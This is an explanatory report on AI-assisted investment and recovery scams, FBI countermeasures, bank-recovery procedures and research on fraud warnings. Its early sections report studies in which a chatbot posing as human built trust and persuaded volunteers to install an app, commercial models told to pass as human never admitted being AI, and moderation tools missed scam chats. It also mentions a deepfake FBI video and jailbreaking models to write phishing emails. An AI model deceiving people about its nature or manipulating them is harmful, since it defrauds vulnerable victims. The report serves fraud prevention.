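Keith Custer, the FBI agent whose father received the fake credit card warning, expects chatbots to automate much of the process in these scams soon, according to KOAA's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible*. In the Myanmar operation that the researchers examined most closely, 87% of about 300 staff worked on first contact and trust-building, which are mostly scripted text conversations.

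### A week of chatting with a person and a program

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a program could build trust as well as a person. They had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks. The program added typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

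On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of volunteers complied when the program asked, compared with 18% when a human partner did. Volunteers also gave the program higher scores for emotional trust, connection and reliability, though the difference in reliability was not statistically significant.

The result for trust is more convincing than the result for the app. With 22 volunteers, 46% and 18% are only about 10 people and 4 people. The paper calls the difference significant, but that depends on how many of the 4 who installed the human partner's app also installed the program's. If all of them did, a standard test for paired results (the exact McNemar test) gives a p-value of 0.03, below the usual 0.05 threshold. If just one of them didn't, the p-value rises to 0.07. Some people may also have wanted the productivity app the program recommended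 more than the puzzle game the human partners recommended.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they wrote without AI. In the compounds, people and software write the messages together, so real victims may seldom deal with a person or an AI working alone, as the volunteers did. Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than sending savings. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and the low stakes, and note that the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day.

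The program's main advantage may have been patience. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Some were briefly suspicious when it forgot their name or introduced itself twice, but they accepted its apology for being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked it out, so most of the clues had probably been there before they were told.

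Asking a new contact "Are you an AI?" is not a useful check. Researchers put five such questions to three commercial models instructed to appear human, asking each question 20 times per model. None of the 300 answers revealed that the contact was an AI. The researchers suggested instead setting tasks that software does badly, such as certain counting problems. This is weak protection, since models keep improving and a human scammer would pass.

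Automatic filters did no better. The researchers generated 250 week-long conversations in the style of these scams, covering only the stages before any request for money, and ran them through three moderation tools. One tool, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the investment scam conversations, and it flagged that 2% for harmless remarks. Although the conversations were artificial, they illustrate how victims may see no suspicious message in the first weeks.

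### Investment clubs that use real shares

The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025, I-070325-PSA) describes "ramp-and-dump", a fraud that doesn't need a fake investment platform. The scammers secretly control a large volume of a low-priced stock. They use social media to attract people to a club on a messaging app, where some members may be bots or fake accounts. Over weeks or months, they persuade members to buy the stock. This raises its price, and the scammers then sell their own shares.

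Suppose the scammers bought a million shares at $1 each. If the members' purchases raise the price to $5 and the scammers sell at an average of $4, they make $3 million. The price then collapses, and the members are left with shares that hardly anyone wants.

By July 2025, complaints that mentioned this fraud had risen at least 300% from 2024. The FBI's annual report counted about 1,600 complaints of investment club scams for the whole year, with losses of $160 million. That is less than 2% of all investment losses, but it averages about $100,000 per complaint.

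The July announcement doesn't mention generative AI, but FINRA (2024), which oversees US brokerage firms, wrote that criminals increasingly use it to make high-quality fake media for these clubs.

Doubting urgent demands is more useful here than in most cryptocurrency scams, because the FBI's warning signs include pressure to act quickly on supposed news, such as a government approval. But being wary of cryptocurrency and gift cards doesn't help, because members may buy real shares through their own brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns that the company may even be listed on a major US exchange. The fake adviser may also ask for screenshots of purchases, which would show the scammers how much members have bought.

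Investment clubs can also lead people to fake platforms. In December 2025 the SEC charged four fake investment clubs and three sham trading platforms, according to Asianet Newsable. Finance Magnates reported that two of the platforms had posted nearly identical notices about nonexistent SEC investigations. Such a notice gives a platform an official-sounding excuse for blocking withdrawals. At this point the advice to verify through official channels would work, because anyone can ask the SEC about the notice.

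### Operation Level Up and victims who don't notice

The FBI also tries to reach victims who may not have noticed the scam. In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, FBI and Secret Service agents contact people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and try to persuade them to stop paying. According to *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025), investigators can find these people by tracing payments back from accounts that receive stolen money, because cryptocurrency transactions appear on a public ledger. Exchanges and social media companies help identify the senders.

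In 2025 the operation notified 3,780 victims, of whom 78% didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimated that it had saved them $225.9 million, or about $59,750 each. It referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

The savings are an estimate of what victims would have lost without the warning. In WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, agent David Paniwozik described an earlier total as money that people "had planned to send to the scammers". The 2025 examples include a victim who was about to cash out $750,000 in retirement savings and another who was going to sell her house to invest $500,000.

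Victims' plans to send more money are an uncertain basis for estimating savings. The estimate would be too high for people who would have failed to get the loan or discovered the scam themselves, and too low for people who had no definite plan but would have kept paying for months. The average saving is plausible, since it is about half the average loss in a cryptocurrency investment complaint and agents reach people partway through the scam. But the FBI hasn't published its method. It could test the estimate by reporting how many people stopped sending cryptocurrency after a warning, which the public ledger should often show.

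By April 2026 the operation had notified almost 9,000 victims and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS. In November the Justice Department (2026) quoted FBI Director Kash Patel as saying that Operation Blackout, the bureau's campaign against scam centers, had warned over 11,000 Americans and prevented more than $690 million in losses. These are probably updated Level Up figures under a new name, because both sets average about $63,000 saved per person.

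Even so, most victims can't count on a call from the FBI. The operation notified 3,780 people in 2025, equal to about 6% of the number who complained about cryptocurrency investment scams that year. The two groups aren't the same, since many people who complain have already realized they were scammed.

The 78% figure describes people who have already started paying, most of whom don't suspect a scam. It isn't the share of all targets who are fooled, because agents look for people who are sending money. The count therefore leaves out anyone who ignored the first message and most of those who became suspicious after a week and stopped.

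This is a serious problem for advice that relies on people noticing something wrong. Telling people to check if they are suspicious would not have prompted about 2,950 of the 3,780 people to do anything. They were not necessarily careless or bad with technology. James Barnacle, an FBI deputy assistant director, told reporters that most victims of these scams are tech-savvy and actively looking for investments, according to Ward.

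### Checks that don't depend on suspicion

Better advice would tell people to act at a set point however confident they feel, ideally when someone they have met only online first mentions an investment. The FBI's December 2024 tip never to send money to such people already covers deposits on a platform they recommend. Investors should apply it to shares too, and never buy anything because an online acquaintance or an unsolicited group suggested it.

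This rule will occasionally reject an honest tip, but that does little harm because people can find plenty of other investments without relying on a wrong-number message from a stranger.

People who are still tempted to invest should talk to someone outside the conversation before the first payment, as the FBI recommends, and again before sending much more money or taking out a loan. That person shouldn't belong to the investment group or be someone the new friend introduced. It helps to choose the person in advance, because a victim who is already excited may pick whoever is most likely to agree. The advice is hardest to follow for the people who need it most. Simon, for example, met "Emily" after the death of his wife of 43 years, whom he might otherwise have asked.

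The FBI also tells people to research the company and confirm that the business and its promoters are properly licensed or registered. In the United States, they can start at Investor.gov, the SEC's website for investors. If an adviser or firm that should be registered doesn't appear, that is a good reason to stop. Finding the name is much weaker evidence that the offer is legitimate, because FINRA has received complaints about scammers who pose as registered investment professionals. An investor who finds a matching name should contact the adviser using details from the official record and ask whether the group is theirs.

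Even a genuine record can mislead. An SEC alert on group chats links to a case in which prosecutors charged a Hong Kong businessman over false adviser forms filed for sham companies in a ramp-and-dump scheme. Checking the broker doesn't help with ramp-and-dump either, since both the broker and the shares may be real. The main warning sign in these clubs is that strangers recruited the investor and told them what to buy.

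Paniwozik suggested checking the registration date of the platform's web address. If it is within the past couple of months, the platform probably isn't legitimate. This check takes a minute and doesn't depend on how professional the site looks. An older address proves little, though, because scammers can buy one or wait before using a new one. He also mentioned bad grammar, dead links and missing contact details. These are still reasons to leave a site, but AI tools can easily fix the grammar and fill the empty pages.

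A successful test withdrawal is the most dangerous check, because it feels like proof that the platform is real. Many fake platforms pay out small sums, just as honest ones do, so the payment barely changes the odds. If a victim deposits $2,000, withdraws $500 as a test and then sends another $50,000, the scammers have given back about 1% of what they received.

Withdrawing the entire balance isn't a safe test either, because scammers who expect $200,000 can afford to return $2,000 plus a profit. The customer can learn something reliable only if a withdrawal is refused. If a platform demands a new payment before it will release money, the customer should send nothing more.

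### From first chat to final "tax"

WMAR-2 News and KOAA reported the case of a woman named Karen, which includes most of these stages. Karen met the scammer on a Korean messaging app, and they chatted for several weeks before the scammer casually mentioned how well she was doing in cryptocurrency and asked whether Karen wanted to try it. None of the June recommendations clearly applied, because the scammer hadn't made an urgent demand or posed as anyone Karen knew.

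Following the rule about people met only online would have stopped the scam here, before Karen lost anything. Talking to a friend, or looking up the platform's registration and the age of its web address, might also have stopped it.

Karen began with $2,000, and the balance seemed to multiply. The scammers promised higher returns for larger investments, and she eventually put in more than $3 million, by her estimate. The time to consult an outsider was before she increased the amount. If she had set a firm limit of $2,000 for the platform, she would have lost only that.

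Before Karen had sent all of the money, the FBI emailed her as part of Operation Level Up to say that it was seeing a lot of activity on her account and thought she was being scammed. She thought the email itself was a scam and continued.

When Karen tried to withdraw her money, the scammers demanded a tax of 20% or 30% of her supposed profits. This was a clear sign of fraud, because real investment platforms don't require customers to send in new money to pay tax on a withdrawal. Karen lost everything she had invested, and refusing to pay the tax would have saved only that payment.

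The June advice would have been most useful to Karen when the FBI's email arrived, because checking it through official channels could have shown her that it was real while she still had money left. Her doubt was reasonable, since scammers pose as FBI agents. But the rule that IC3 never makes the first contact doesn't cover Level Up agents, who work for the FBI itself. They email first and then phone, and Barnacle said they give people a way to verify who they are.

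An address ending in .gov is a good sign, but it is safer to look up the number of the local FBI field office and call it, as WMAR-2 News recommends. The agents never ask for money or offer to keep it safe. They ask the victim to stop sending it, and a victim who isn't sure whether to believe them can stop sending money while checking.

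## Reporting to the bank and the FBI

The last piece of the June advice, to report quickly, is for people who have already paid. They should call their bank first and then file a complaint with IC3. Speed matters most for bank transfers, because a bank can return stolen money only while it is still in an account that somebody can freeze.

### The first calls

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona set out the order of the first two steps in May 2026, in *U.S. Attorney's Office and FBI Phoenix Highlight Email Scams and Preventive Measures*. The third step follows from the FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

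1. Call the bank that sent the money and say that you have been scammed. Give the date, time, amount and transaction number, your own account number, and the receiving bank and account number. Ask your bank to recall the payment and to send the receiving bank a "Hold Harmless Letter".
2. File a complaint at ic3.gov with the same details.
3. Save a copy of the complaint before closing the page, and keep the original emails, receipts and chat logs.

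A recall is a request from the sending bank to the receiving bank to return a payment. The receiving bank may hesitate because its own customer could sue if the payment turns out to be genuine. A hold harmless letter, or letter of indemnity, is a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if that happens. Customers should use these terms on the phone, since a general request for a refund may not start the same process. The FBI warns that banks' policies differ, so it is also worth asking exactly what the bank will do.

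One person can call the bank while another fills in the complaint, because the FBI lets people file on someone else's behalf. The National Elder Fraud Hotline (833-372-8311) helps older victims with the form. It is open only on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time, so someone who discovers a scam on a Friday evening shouldn't wait for it to reopen. Nobody at IC3 will reply to the complaint, and the FBI tells people with a time-sensitive case to also contact local law enforcement directly.

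The Arizona prosecutors want victims to contact the bank and law enforcement "ideally within 24 hours", and warn that the chance of recovery is severely limited after that. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, says it is most likely to stop or recover a wire transfer if law enforcement hears about it within 72 hours. These figures don't conflict, since both describe odds that worsen with time and neither is a cutoff. But neither office gives recovery rates by the hour, so it is unclear how much waiting until the second day reduces a victim's chance of recovery.

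FinCEN counts the 72 hours from the transaction, not from when the victim discovers the scam. A home buyer who wires a down payment to a scammer may not find out until the real title company asks where the money is. Calling the company on a known number right after sending the wire, to confirm that it arrived, could save days. In a long investment scam, the first payments may be months old when the victim realizes, but the latest may be only hours old, so it is the one to mention to the bank first.

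### What to put in the complaint

The IC3 form has seven steps, and the victim can't save it and finish later. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide from the Justice Department, tells people to use a laptop or desktop computer and to type their account of the scam in a separate document first. It identifies the transactions and the scammer's contact details as the most important information. A long story about how the scam unfolded doesn't help, and the description box holds only 3,500 characters.

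The transaction details to report depend on how the victim paid. The table combines the fields on the FBI's form with FinCEN's requirements for transfers abroad.

| Payment | What to report |
|---|---|
| Bank transfer within the US | Names and numbers of both accounts, both banks, the routing number, date and amount |
| Bank transfer abroad | The same, plus the currency, the countries of both bank branches and the receiving bank's SWIFT code |
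| Payment app | The email address or phone number linked to the recipient's account |
| Cryptocurrency | Sending and receiving addresses, type and amount of currency, date and time, and transaction ID |
| Cryptocurrency kiosk | The same, plus the operator's name and the kiosk's street address |
| Gift or prepaid card | Type of card, date and amount |

Official guidance conflicts on where to put these details. The Office for Victims of Crime says the transaction fields are optional and the information can go in the description box instead. But the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a one-page summary for victims and banks, calls it "vital" to put all required data, including banking information, in the fields provided. The FBI's advice is the safer choice for anyone trying to get a transfer frozen, because an automated system does the first sorting and may miss an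 account number in the middle of a paragraph.

The form has room for ten transactions, which is enough for most victims. But the FBI has seen account takeovers in which criminals sent 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once. Entering 50 transfers individually would take five complaints, so the victim should start with the largest and most recent.

The form doesn't accept attachments, so victims have to keep screenshots and documents in case an investigator asks for them. They should leave out Social Security numbers and dates of birth. They can't cancel or edit a complaint after filing it, but they can file a new one and mark it as an update.

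### How the Financial Fraud Kill Chain works

The Financial Fraud Kill Chain is the FBI's procedure for asking banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. IC3's Recovery Asset Team, which the FBI set up in February 2018, runs it. The FBI's description of the domestic process and the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* give these steps:

1. IC3's automated system forwards promising complaints to the team.
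2. The team checks that the complaint is complete and meets certain thresholds.
3. If the money went to a US account, the team sends the details to its contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account.
4. If the money has already moved to another account, which the FBI calls a "second hop", the team can ask for a freeze there too. It needs to know where the money went, which the first receiving bank can usually see.
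5. If the money went abroad, the team passes the case to FinCEN, the FBI's office for the country concerned and an FBI field office in the US. FinCEN then asks its counterpart in that country to stop the money and send it back.

The FBI doesn't state the thresholds in either document, and its brochure on IC3 mentions only "certain reporting criteria". *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from ALTA, the trade association for title insurers, gives an older version. An international transfer then had to be for at least $50,000 and no more than 72 hours old, and the bank had to have already started a recall through SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. The rules may have changed since. Victims can't tell in advance whether their case qualifies, so the FBI's advice to file a report regardless of the amount makes sense.

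Transfers abroad are harder because FinCEN can't order a foreign bank to act. It shares intelligence and encourages the other country's authorities to act under their own laws. If a qualifying complaint lacks information FinCEN requires, the team may have to get it through the victim's local FBI office, which causes delay.

A house purchase in August 2025 shows how the domestic procedure can work. The buyers were about to close when they received an email from someone impersonating their attorneys, and they wired more than $449,000 to the account it named. After discovering the fraud, they told their bank, and their attorneys tried without success to contact the receiving bank. The buyers' complaint then reached the Recovery Asset Team, which asked the receiving bank to freeze the money. The bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

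The buyers were lucky that the scammers had left the money in the first account. If $400,000 had already been moved, a freeze there would have saved only about $49,000, and the team would have had to trace the rest. The FBI doesn't report how many hours had passed, whether the bank placed the hold before or after the team's request, or when the buyers got their money back. The case is still a good reason to file with IC3 even after calling the bank, since the attorneys' own attempts had failed.

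Two linked cases show how one complaint can protect someone else. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from a title company, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. The team got the receiving account frozen and learned that other victims had sent money there too. The account's owner was also a scam victim. The criminals had told the owner to forward $1 million to Hong Kong, so the team also started the international procedure.

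A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the Oregon bank was able to recall it. The Missouri victim's complaint therefore helped recover money that another victim had already sent, a benefit beyond the warning to others that Machtinger had described.

### What the 58% success rate means

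The FBI chose those cases as examples of success, so its 2025 totals give a more balanced picture. The figure for attempted theft through transfers abroad is the total minus the domestic figure.

| Kill chain cases in 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833.0 million | $507.0 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331.0 million | $172.0 million | 52% |
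| All | 3,900 | $1,163.9 million | $679.0 million | 58% |
| Victims aged 60 or over (included above) | 642 | $65.4 million | $32.9 million | 50% |

In the same year, IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints with $20.877 billion in losses. The team started the procedure for about one complaint in 260, and the money frozen equaled about 3% of all losses. The first comparison is a little unfair, because many complainants lost nothing or made payments that no bank could freeze. But even excluding all losses involving cryptocurrency, the frozen money was only about 7% of the remaining losses.

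The 58% success rate covers only the cases the team took on, which had to be complete and meet its thresholds. A victim who reported after a month or left out the account number may not have been counted. The FBI's figures therefore don't show that a victim has a better than even chance of getting the money back.

The rate also counts dollars rather than people. If the team got $1 million frozen for one victim while nine others lost $50,000 each, the success rate would be 69%, although nine of the ten victims got nothing. The real figures give more weight to large cases. The average attempted theft was about $298,000, compared with an average loss of $20,699 for all complaints. People aged 60 or over made up 16% of the incidents but less than 6% of the money, so their lower rate of 50% hardly affects the overall rate.

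Frozen money isn't necessarily returned. The FBI labels the 61% for domestic cases a "Recovery Rate" in its one-page summary, but it is the share of money frozen. FinCEN reports the amounts stopped and recovered separately for transfers abroad. Since 2015 it has helped stop $1.8 billion and recover over $1 billion, or roughly 56% of the amount stopped. Some of the rest may still come back, since a foreign court or agency can take a long time to release money.

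If victims recovered the same share of all the money the FBI got frozen in 2025, they got back about a third of what the criminals tried to steal. That estimate is probably too low, because money in a US account should be easier to return. The true figure is likely between a third and 58%, and it applies only to the small group of victims whose cases the team accepted.

### When the victim paid in cryptocurrency

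The kill chain works best for business email compromise (BEC) and similar scams, in which the victim sends a large bank transfer and discovers the fraud soon afterward. It helps much less with investment scams, which cause most of the AI-related losses.

The mismatch is clearest among older victims. Of the 642 kill chain incidents involving people aged 60 or over, 360 were tech support scams or account takeovers, and 104 were BEC or real estate cases. Only 64 were investment or cryptocurrency cases, yet investment fraud cost this age group $3.5 billion in 2025, 45% of its total losses. The team started the procedure for about one in 264 of the group's investment complaints, compared with about one in 68 of its BEC and real estate complaints. The $32.9 million frozen for older victims was about 0.4% of the $7.7 billion they reported losing.

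The FBI doesn't publish kill chain results for AI-related complaints. But at least 74% of AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, so the results for those victims were probably closer to 0.4% than to 58%.

A cryptocurrency transfer has no receiving bank that could freeze it, and nobody can reverse it. But many victims first send money from a bank to an exchange, a company that sells cryptocurrency, and then send the coins to the scammer. If the exchange hasn't yet sent the coins, the victim may still be able to stop the transfer, so calling both the bank and the exchange immediately is worthwhile. The FBI reports that agents in Operation Level Up used the kill chain several times to reverse wires and return the money.

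Once the coins are gone, a victim's best remaining option is to help investigators trace them. According to the FBI's *Cryptocurrency* page, the public ledger lets law enforcement follow money in ways that other financial systems don't allow. The trail is much harder to use once the coins reach an exchange in a country with weak controls on money laundering. Tracing can lead to a seizure, but a victim shouldn't count on one.

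The most useful detail is the transaction ID, or hash, which identifies one transfer on the ledger. An investigator can use it to look up the addresses, amount and time. Victims sometimes have only an address, which identifies a wallet rather than a payment. A Bitcoin or Ethereum hash has 64 characters, not counting any "0x" at the start, and an address is shorter. Victims should copy the hash from the exchange or wallet app that sent the coins, because the scammers control the transaction history on the fake investment platform.

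People who can't find these details should still report. In its guidance for cryptocurrency victims, the FBI also asks for the websites and apps the scammers told them to use, the exchanges involved and a timeline.

### Scammers who offer to get the money back

Someone who has lost their savings and heard nothing from IC3 is an easy target for a recovery scam, in which criminals offer to retrieve the money for a fee. The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about these scams in 2025, with $1.4 billion in losses.

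The FBI notes that the $1.4 billion may include losses from the earlier scam as well as payments to the second set of scammers. Earlier losses probably make up most of it, since the average is about $133,000 per complaint, not far above the $117,000 for cryptocurrency investment scams. In a 2024 announcement about fake law firms, the FBI put reported losses among cryptocurrency victims at just over $9.9 million for the year to February 2024. That figure covers only one type of recovery scam in an earlier year, so the total lost to the second scam in 2025 remains unknown.

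The fake lawyers claim to have received the victim's case from the FBI or another agency. They ask for bank details, an initial fee or "back taxes". In an August 2025 update, the FBI described more elaborate versions. Some scammers tell victims that their money is in a foreign bank and direct them to open an account on a fake website for that bank. Others add the victim to a WhatsApp group with supposed bank staff and attorneys, who ask for a payment to verify the victim's identity. Some cite a regulator that doesn't exist, such as the "International Financial Trading Commission".

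These scammers often know the exact amounts and dates of the victim's earlier transfers. The people who ran the first scam have the same information and can use it or sell it, so it doesn't prove that the scammers have seen an official file, even if it seems to.

Other recovery scammers pose as the FBI. In an April 2025 warning, the FBI (2025) said it had received more than 100 reports of people impersonating IC3 since December 2023. In one version, scammers used female profiles to join online groups for fraud victims and pretended to be victims. They referred real victims to "Jaime Quin", the supposed "Chief Director" of IC3, who claimed on Telegram to have recovered their money and then asked for their financial information.

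The FBI's update of 20 July 2026 added two schemes. In one, a victim who begins to suspect fraud threatens to report the scammers to the FBI. Someone posing as an FBI agent then contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger and sends a link to "update" their IC3 complaint. The link may install malicious software or collect more financial data. Victims should therefore stop replying to scammers and not mention any plan to report them, because the threat won't get the money back and gives the scammers an idea for their next approach.

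The other scheme uses AI. In a deepfake video on social media, a senior FBI leader appears to urge people to file complaints on a copy of the IC3 website. The copy has a single form, which gives the scammers the visitor's name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. Every other link leads back to the home page. After submitting the form, the visitor gets a reference number and a promise that someone will be in touch.

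Someone who has never seen the real site could easily mistake the fake one for it. The reference number doesn't help tell them apart, because both forms produce one. The fake form's lack of questions about bank accounts and transactions is a better clue, but the scammers could add those at any time. The web address is more reliable, which is why the FBI wants people to type www.ic3.gov themselves.

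### How to tell whether the FBI is really calling

Like the "Never Ever" rules, those in the FBI's announcements are mostly about what real officials will never do.

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| Someone from "IC3" calls, emails or messages | Fake: IC3 never contacts people directly |
| An IC3 profile appears on Facebook, Telegram or another platform | Fake: IC3 has no social media presence |
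| Someone asks for a fee, tax or deposit to recover money | Fake: law enforcement doesn't charge victims |
| A law firm claims to be an official partner of the government | Fake: no law firm has that status |
| "IC3" refers the victim to a recovery company | Fake: IC3 doesn't work with law firms or cryptocurrency services to recover money |
| An FBI agent from a field office calls about a complaint | Possibly real: call the field office to check |

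The last row is the difficult one because, although IC3 doesn't investigate cases, it passes complaints to FBI field offices and other agencies, which may contact the victim. A real agent might ask for a bank account number if a complaint about a transfer abroad lacks one. A victim who refuses to talk to anyone claiming to be from the FBI could therefore miss the chance of a freeze. Trusting the caller is worse, since scammers also copy the names, phone numbers and credentials of real officials. As with an email from Operation Level Up, the victim should call the field office and ask whether the agent is handling the case.

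Some of the FBI's advice on checking lawyers is weaker. In August 2025 it suggested asking for video verification or a photo of a law license, and treated unwillingness to appear on camera as a warning sign. But in December 2024 it had already described AI-generated video in live calls, and a photo of a license is even easier to fake. As with investment advisers, it is safer to look the lawyer up in official records, here the state bar's, and call the firm on a number found independently.

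Victims who come across a fake IC3 site or profile should report it at the real ic3.gov and include the link. If it appeared on social media, they should also report it to the platform. The FBI asks for these reports even from people who haven't lost money to the impostor.

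## Whether public warnings reduce losses, and what they leave to banks and platforms

Banks and the FBI recover so little stolen money that most protection has to come before the victim pays. Public warnings are the cheapest form of protection, but little evidence shows that they reduce losses. Researchers have mostly measured whether people know the advice or resist a test scam, because both are much easier to measure than money lost. Someone can know the advice and still fall for a test scam, or resist a test scam and still lose money to a real one a year later.

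### What training changes, and for how long

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough experiment, described in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* In May 2019 they randomly divided 1,976 US adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, one read the same information, and one got no lesson. The lesson covered five sales techniques: promises of huge returns, claims of expertise, claims that many similar people have already invested, urgency, and small gifts that make the target feel obliged.

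Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine one, on a scale from 1 to 10. The fraudulent offers averaged 5.4 in the untrained group, 3.2 in the video group and 3.0 in the text group, so training lowered the ratings by about 40%. The genuine offer's ratings differed much less, at 5.1 without training, 4.8 after the video and 4.5 after the text, so the lesson mostly helped people tell the fraudulent offers from the genuine one.

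Six months later, the effect of a single lesson was gone. Participants who had also received a reminder after three months still rated the fraudulent offers about 0.55 points (9.5%) lower than the untrained group did, but this was only about a quarter of the original effect, just three months after the reminder. In the untrained group, 43% correctly answered all five questions about checking an investment, and the reminder raised that share by nine percentage points.

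These ratings don't mean that 40% or even 9.5% fewer people would lose money. Participants had nothing at stake and judged short written offers, while real investment scammers may spend weeks winning a victim's trust. Even the people who got the reminder were keener on the fraudulent offers (5.2) than on the genuine ones (4.6).

The training also helped less among the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, who may need it most. The reminder had almost no effect on them. Those in this group who had only read the text were less likely than untrained people to expect the fraudulent offers to lose them money. The video did not have this effect, which is a reason to prefer it.

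Other training has only made people more suspicious in general. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults judged real and scam emails before and after a lesson. Neither age group got better at telling them apart, but participants tended to label emails as scams. The researchers think this caution may still protect people. It could if they call the supposed sender to check, but someone who deletes a genuine fraud alert from their bank is worse off. The training by Burke and colleagues may have worked better because the investment offers they used displayed the same techniques their lesson had described.

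Simulated scams come closer to real life than questionnaires. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, a fictitious government agency contacted older people about a possible breach of their retirement benefit accounts. Most (68.5%) ignored it and 15.1% responded warily, but 16.4% engaged without skepticism. Nearly three-quarters of these, about 12% of everyone contacted, gave personal information. People with less awareness of scams were more vulnerable, but so were people with weaker cognition or financial literacy. The result therefore doesn't show that raising awareness would have protected them.

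AI-written messages can also fool older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that some of the 108 older volunteers in California who were sent AI-written phishing emails clicked the links. The study didn't compare people with and without training, so it can't show whether a warning would have helped.

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes two older experiments that tested warnings with simulated scams. In one of them, in 2003, volunteers for the AARP Foundation phoned 119 people whose names were on call lists the FBI had seized from fraudsters. They warned some about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television. When a fake sales call followed within five days, the people who had been warned were significantly less likely to fall for the pitch.

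A 2014 study used the same method with 895 past fraud victims, but waited two or four weeks before the fake call. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals than a warning about a different one, but seemed to weaken with time, while the warning about a different scam did not. That is mildly encouraging for general advice like the FBI's, which doesn't depend on people recognizing a particular script. But in both experiments a volunteer had phoned each person, which is very different from publishing a list of tips.

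### What happens to real fraud

Jensen and colleagues also studied real cases at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. In September 2020 the bank sent a short message through its online banking portal, mainly to clients over 40, warning about callers posing as the bank, the tax authorities or the police. The bank told clients to hang up on anyone who asked for their personal number or login code, and then call the bank. This is very close to the FBI's advice on checking identity.

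The researchers compared 247 clients who were defrauded in the six months before or after the message with 1,200 other clients. They tested whether fraud changed differently among people who got the message, and separately compared clients on either side of the age limit. Neither comparison showed a significant effect, and the average loss per case didn't change detectably either. The message was relevant to most cases, since 149 of the 247 victims had lost their login details to a caller.

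The study could have missed a modest benefit, because the comparison around the age limit included only 37 fraud cases. Many clients may never have read the message, and the results from Burke and colleagues suggest that the effect of a single message would soon fade. One of the bank's fraud experts also pointed out that it's odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

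Letters to known victims have worked better. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with older people who had paid mail scammers. One group got a letter from the US Postal Inspection Service, a second got the letter and five more mailings at two-week intervals, and a third got nothing. The mailings significantly reduced repeat victimization.

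This is better evidence than a test scam because the fraud was real. But the letter told each person that they had already paid a scammer and might be targeted again, which is much harder to ignore than a poster. The evidence therefore supports direct warnings like those in Operation Level Up more than announcements to the general public.

There is good evidence that people can learn the advice in general public warnings, and some evidence that they can use it in a test soon afterward. No study described here shows that these warnings reduce the money people lose.

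National totals can't show whether public warnings reduce losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, the first full year of the "Take a Beat" campaign, but they might have risen more without it. A successful campaign can also raise reported losses by prompting more victims to report, even if scammers steal no more than before. Jensen and colleagues cite a study finding that a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand increased reporting.

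A large bank could get a much better answer by sending a warning to a random half of its customers. Suppose it has 10 million customers and 1 in 1,000 loses money to a scam each year. The unwarned half would have about 5,000 victims a year. If the warning prevented 10% of cases, the warned half would have about 500 fewer, well above the difference of about 100 that chance would typically produce. The bank could also compare the amounts lost and repeat the warning to see whether reminders help.

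### Who should have to notice the scam

Advice to the public relies on the victim to stop a scam, and the victim is usually the only person in the transaction being deceived. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America argued in *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), his testimony for a Senate Aging Committee hearing on 29 July 2026, that individual vigilance is no longer enough. The federation wants education to supplement companies' legal duties instead of replacing them.

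The strongest example in the testimony is about data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. In a 2021 settlement, the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $127.5 million to victims after selling lists of vulnerable older people to scammers. Learning about scams would not have taken those people's names off the lists.

Winters is less convincing in blaming generative AI for an explosion in losses. In the testimony's figures, losses reported to the FBI rose 97% from 2019 to 2021, 81% from 2021 to 2023 and 67% from 2023 to 2025, so they were growing faster before generative AI tools were widely available. But the case for holding companies responsible doesn't depend on AI, since a data broker can sell the same list to a scammer who uses a telephone and a script.

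Companies reply that none of them sees the whole scam. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee made the same point in a July 2026 report. A bank sees the payment but not the messages that led to it, a phone company sees the call but not where the money went, and a platform sees the fake profile but not the money leaving the victim's bank account. The American Bankers Association says the problem is too large for any one bank or industry.

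This is a good reason not to make one company pay for everything, but a poor reason to rely on victims. A bank can notice, without reading the messages, that a retired customer who normally spends $2,000 a month is sending $80,000 to a new recipient. Its employees see only part of what is happening, but unlike the victim, they haven't spent weeks being persuaded to trust the scammer.

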